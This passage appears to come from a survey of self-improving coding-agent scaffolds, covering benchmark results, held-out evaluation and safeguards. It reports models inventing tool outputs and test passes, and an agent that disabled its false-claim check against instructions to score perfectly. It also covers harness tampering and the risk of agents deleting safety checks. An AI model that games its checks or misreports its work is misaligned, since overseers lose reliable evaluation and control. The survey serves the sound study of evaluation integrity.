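The SWE-bench scaffold transferred well to new models, but the Polyglot scaffold hardly helped them, perhaps because it mainly made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Each agent was also tested on the other's benchmark. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, while the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. These gains make it unlikely that the agents had merely memorised answers from the hidden tests, and the researchers found no sign of this when they inspected the code.

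The scores themselves are out of date. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of SWE-bench tasks with a command line as its only tool.

### The agent that disabled its own test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool command and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the model invented a record of passing tests that it had never run. The record stayed in the model's input, and the model later treated its code as tested.

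Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to search for agents that would not do this. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three programming tasks. An agent earned up to one point for making no false claims, and could earn the second only if it also used real tools throughout. Over 150 iterations, some agents improved honestly. The best of these scored 1.67, partly by detecting invented results and removing them from the text.

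Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had not solved the problem. It had disabled something the check relied on to detect false claims, despite explicit instructions to leave it alone. A designer who looked only at the scores would have chosen this agent over the honest one. The researchers discovered this because the archive records every change to the code.

They had already hidden the scoring code from the agents. When they did not hide it, agents gamed the score more often.

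### Why the measure must lie outside the search

Write $\tau_m$ for the record of what an agent with form $m$ did, and $V$ for the rule that turns the record into a score. The search compares agents by

$$V(\tau_m).$$

A change to $m$ should affect the score only by changing what the agent does. In the experiment on false claims, the agents could not edit $V$, but their own code produced part of $\tau_m$. An agent could therefore change the record without improving its behaviour.

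A search over an agent's form must not be able to edit how it is scored, including the test tasks, the scoring code and the records that code reads. This experiment showed that telling the agent not to touch them is not enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems a part that they cannot modify, which could evaluate and halt the rest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, also relied heavily on outside judgement, with its user interpreting the results and removing bad rules.

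In Lin and colleagues' search, the model that edits the scaffold can write only to the scaffold's own folder. It can read the scoring program, the run records and the language model's settings, but cannot change them, so it also cannot raise the score by switching to a stronger model or allowing more reasoning.

An agent can exploit a flawed measure even if it cannot edit it. Sims's creatures could not change the formula that scored their speed, but they still earned points by falling over. The DGM's ordinary coding runs may have had problems as well. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to look for integrity problems, including faulty record-keeping as well as inflated scores. The model flagged 63.1% of the iterations, and some of the problems persisted in the final best agents.

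### How much improvement remains on new tasks

Many studies of automatic scaffold improvement report results on the same tasks that guided the search. Lin and colleagues, for example, raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds. When they tested the finished scaffold on SWE-bench, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the same method on a revised Terminal-Bench, with separate tasks for the search and the final test. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. The experiment had only 34 test tasks, so it could have missed a small gain, but it showed no evidence of a large one.

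Wang and colleagues also asked whether the computation would be better used for repeated attempts. Agents with an unchanged scaffold solved 82.0% of tasks in five independent attempts when tests were available to pick out a correct solution. Agents with an evolving scaffold solved 79.0% in at least one of five attempts and averaged 69.7% per attempt. Some of the improvement credited to better scaffolds in other studies may therefore come from trying more often.

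The result was different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of long, unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent must discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could revise only its approach to a game, and 77.5 when it could also edit its scaffold, with the same limit on actions. It wrote tools for the game it was playing, such as one that compares successive images. These edits had to help with only one game, so the result does not show that the scaffold would be useful elsewhere.

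### HarnessOpt-Bench

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker et al., 2026) compares how well five models improve another agent's scaffold. The model editing the scaffold, called the optimizer, receives detailed results on one set of tasks and only a total score on a second. The benchmark then tests the optimizer's final scaffold on a third, unseen set. The software environment prevents the optimizer from altering the tasks, the scoring or the language model inside the agent.

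The main experiment had 180 runs on four kinds of task. The benchmark reports the share of possible improvement that each run achieved,

$$g = \frac{\text{final score} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}.$$

Claude Opus 5 was the best optimizer. On OfficeQA, which has questions about business documents, it raised the score from 34% to between 74% and 78% on average, depending on the coding tool it worked in. That is 60% to 67% of the possible improvement. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the score from 24% to between 39% and 45%, which is 19% to 28% of the possible improvement.

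Those runs began with deliberately simple scaffolds. Ursekar and colleagues also tried stronger starting points on Terminal-Bench and GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for general assistants. The table shows averages across all five optimizers.

| Tasks | Starting scaffold | Starting score | Share of possible improvement | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0.0% | 31.0% | 31.0 |
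| GAIA | OpenCode, an existing agent | 47.5% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6% | 2.3% | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Non-working stub | 0.0% | 30.9% | 30.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 13.2% | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 1.9% | 1.2 |

Current optimizers can turn a poor scaffold into a decent one but add little to a good one. Outside GAIA, the improved scaffolds also kept only part of their gain when the researchers swapped in a different model.

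In 115 of the 162 runs with a score on the second set, the final scaffold scored lower on the unseen tasks than the optimizer's best score on the second set. Some of this could happen by chance. Suppose the optimizer tests ten scaffolds on 66 tasks each, and each scaffold would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. The luckiest will typically score nearly 60%, and the optimizer will pick it. Ursekar and colleagues cannot separate this effect from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. They call the benchmark "hack-resistant, not hackproof", because repeated feedback may still reward tricks that suit a fixed test.

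### Rejecting edits that suit only one task

In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make improvements to an agent's scaffold more general. Their system, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that refers to a particular task or test, as well as code that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. It also asks the agent where the scaffold hindered it and checks the answers against the record of the run. It develops changes to the tools and to the written guidance separately, then merges the useful ones.

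The search used 50 SWE-bench tasks and GPT-5.4, leaving 450 tasks for the final test. The lower rows of the table add one part of HarnessCompass at a time.

| Scaffold | Rounds of search | Search tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 0 | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Method of Lin and colleagues | 20 | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Rule against task-specific edits | 2 | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Rule and agent's feedback | 12 | 66.0% | 55.8% |
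| Complete HarnessCompass | 5 | 66.0% | 60.4% |

Lin and colleagues' method kept about a third of its gain on new tasks, while the complete HarnessCompass kept about three-quarters. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the finished scaffold raised the score across all 500 tasks from 70.0% to 73.8%.

Adding the agent's feedback raised the score on the search tasks by 4 points but lowered it on new tasks by 2.6. The change would have counted as progress if only the search tasks had been scored. The sizes of these changes are uncertain, since 4 points on 50 tasks is only two tasks, but the result shows why the final test needs tasks that were not used to guide the search.

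### Safeguards that the agent cannot edit

A scaffold evolved on one benchmark may do badly at other kinds of work. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, evolved a scaffold on five benchmarks at once, including programming, office questions and customer service at a bank. The same model solved tasks and then edited the scaffold it was running on, which began as 49 lines of code. Each of the five rounds used 60 new tasks.

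On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, the average score rose by 5.3 points for GLM-5.3 and 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought both about level with professionally built scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.2.

Luna had added a feature that shortened long conversations by deleting earlier messages, sometimes including the user's request. The agent then spent longer on its tasks. Luna attributed this to repeated, useless attempts and cut the remaining history further, eventually from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's system accepts any new scaffold that runs, without checking whether it scores better than the old one, so nothing stopped the decline. The task score fell too, so this was not reward hacking.

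Xu also tested Sol's scaffold on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average rose by 12.5 points, but mainly because one score went from 34% to 90%. The original scaffold had often failed on that benchmark when a search returned more text than the model could accept, and the new one shortened such results. The other four scores rose by an average of only 1.6 points.

Although the agent could rewrite its whole scaffold, Xu kept the safeguards outside it:

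- A fixed program called the model, ran the commands and recorded everything.
- A separate check accepted changes only to the scaffold itself.
- The agent worked in an isolated environment, with very limited internet access while it edited.
- Reference answers and grading tests entered the environment only after the agent had finished a task.
- A program scanned the evaluation records for signs of cheating, and other agents examined the suspicious cases.

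Xu found no confirmed cheating in the reported evaluations, though the scan could have missed an unfamiliar method. The evaluations included no comparison without the safeguards, so we can't tell how much the safeguards contributed.

Xu warns that a self-editing agent could also remove safety restrictions written into its scaffold. This risk applies to the safety-focused scaffolds in the previous section, because their protections are often prompts or reviewing agents inside the scaffold. An agent that could edit such a scaffold to solve more tasks might delete a safety check that slowed it down. Xu recommends keeping safeguards outside the scaffold and reviewing the evolved code before use.

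### What task success leaves out

Apart from the DGM experiment on false claims, all these searches optimize task success, such as passing a project's tests or giving an answer that a grader accepts. Held-out tasks show whether an agent can score well on new problems of the same kind, but not whether the score measures what the designer wants. A coding agent could pass every test on a new project and still leave a security hole that no test covers.

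None of the studies measured the intended goal with a separate true reward, a role AgentBreeder's helpfulness score roughly filled. Xu's scan for cheating comes close, but it checks for particular kinds of misconduct, not how well the agent serves its user. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could worsen an agent's misalignment over successive generations.

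Their test for false claims could have been a second measure of the agent that reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, since an agent can solve more tasks while still inventing some of its test results. That comparison would be reliable only if the records came from software that the agent could not edit.
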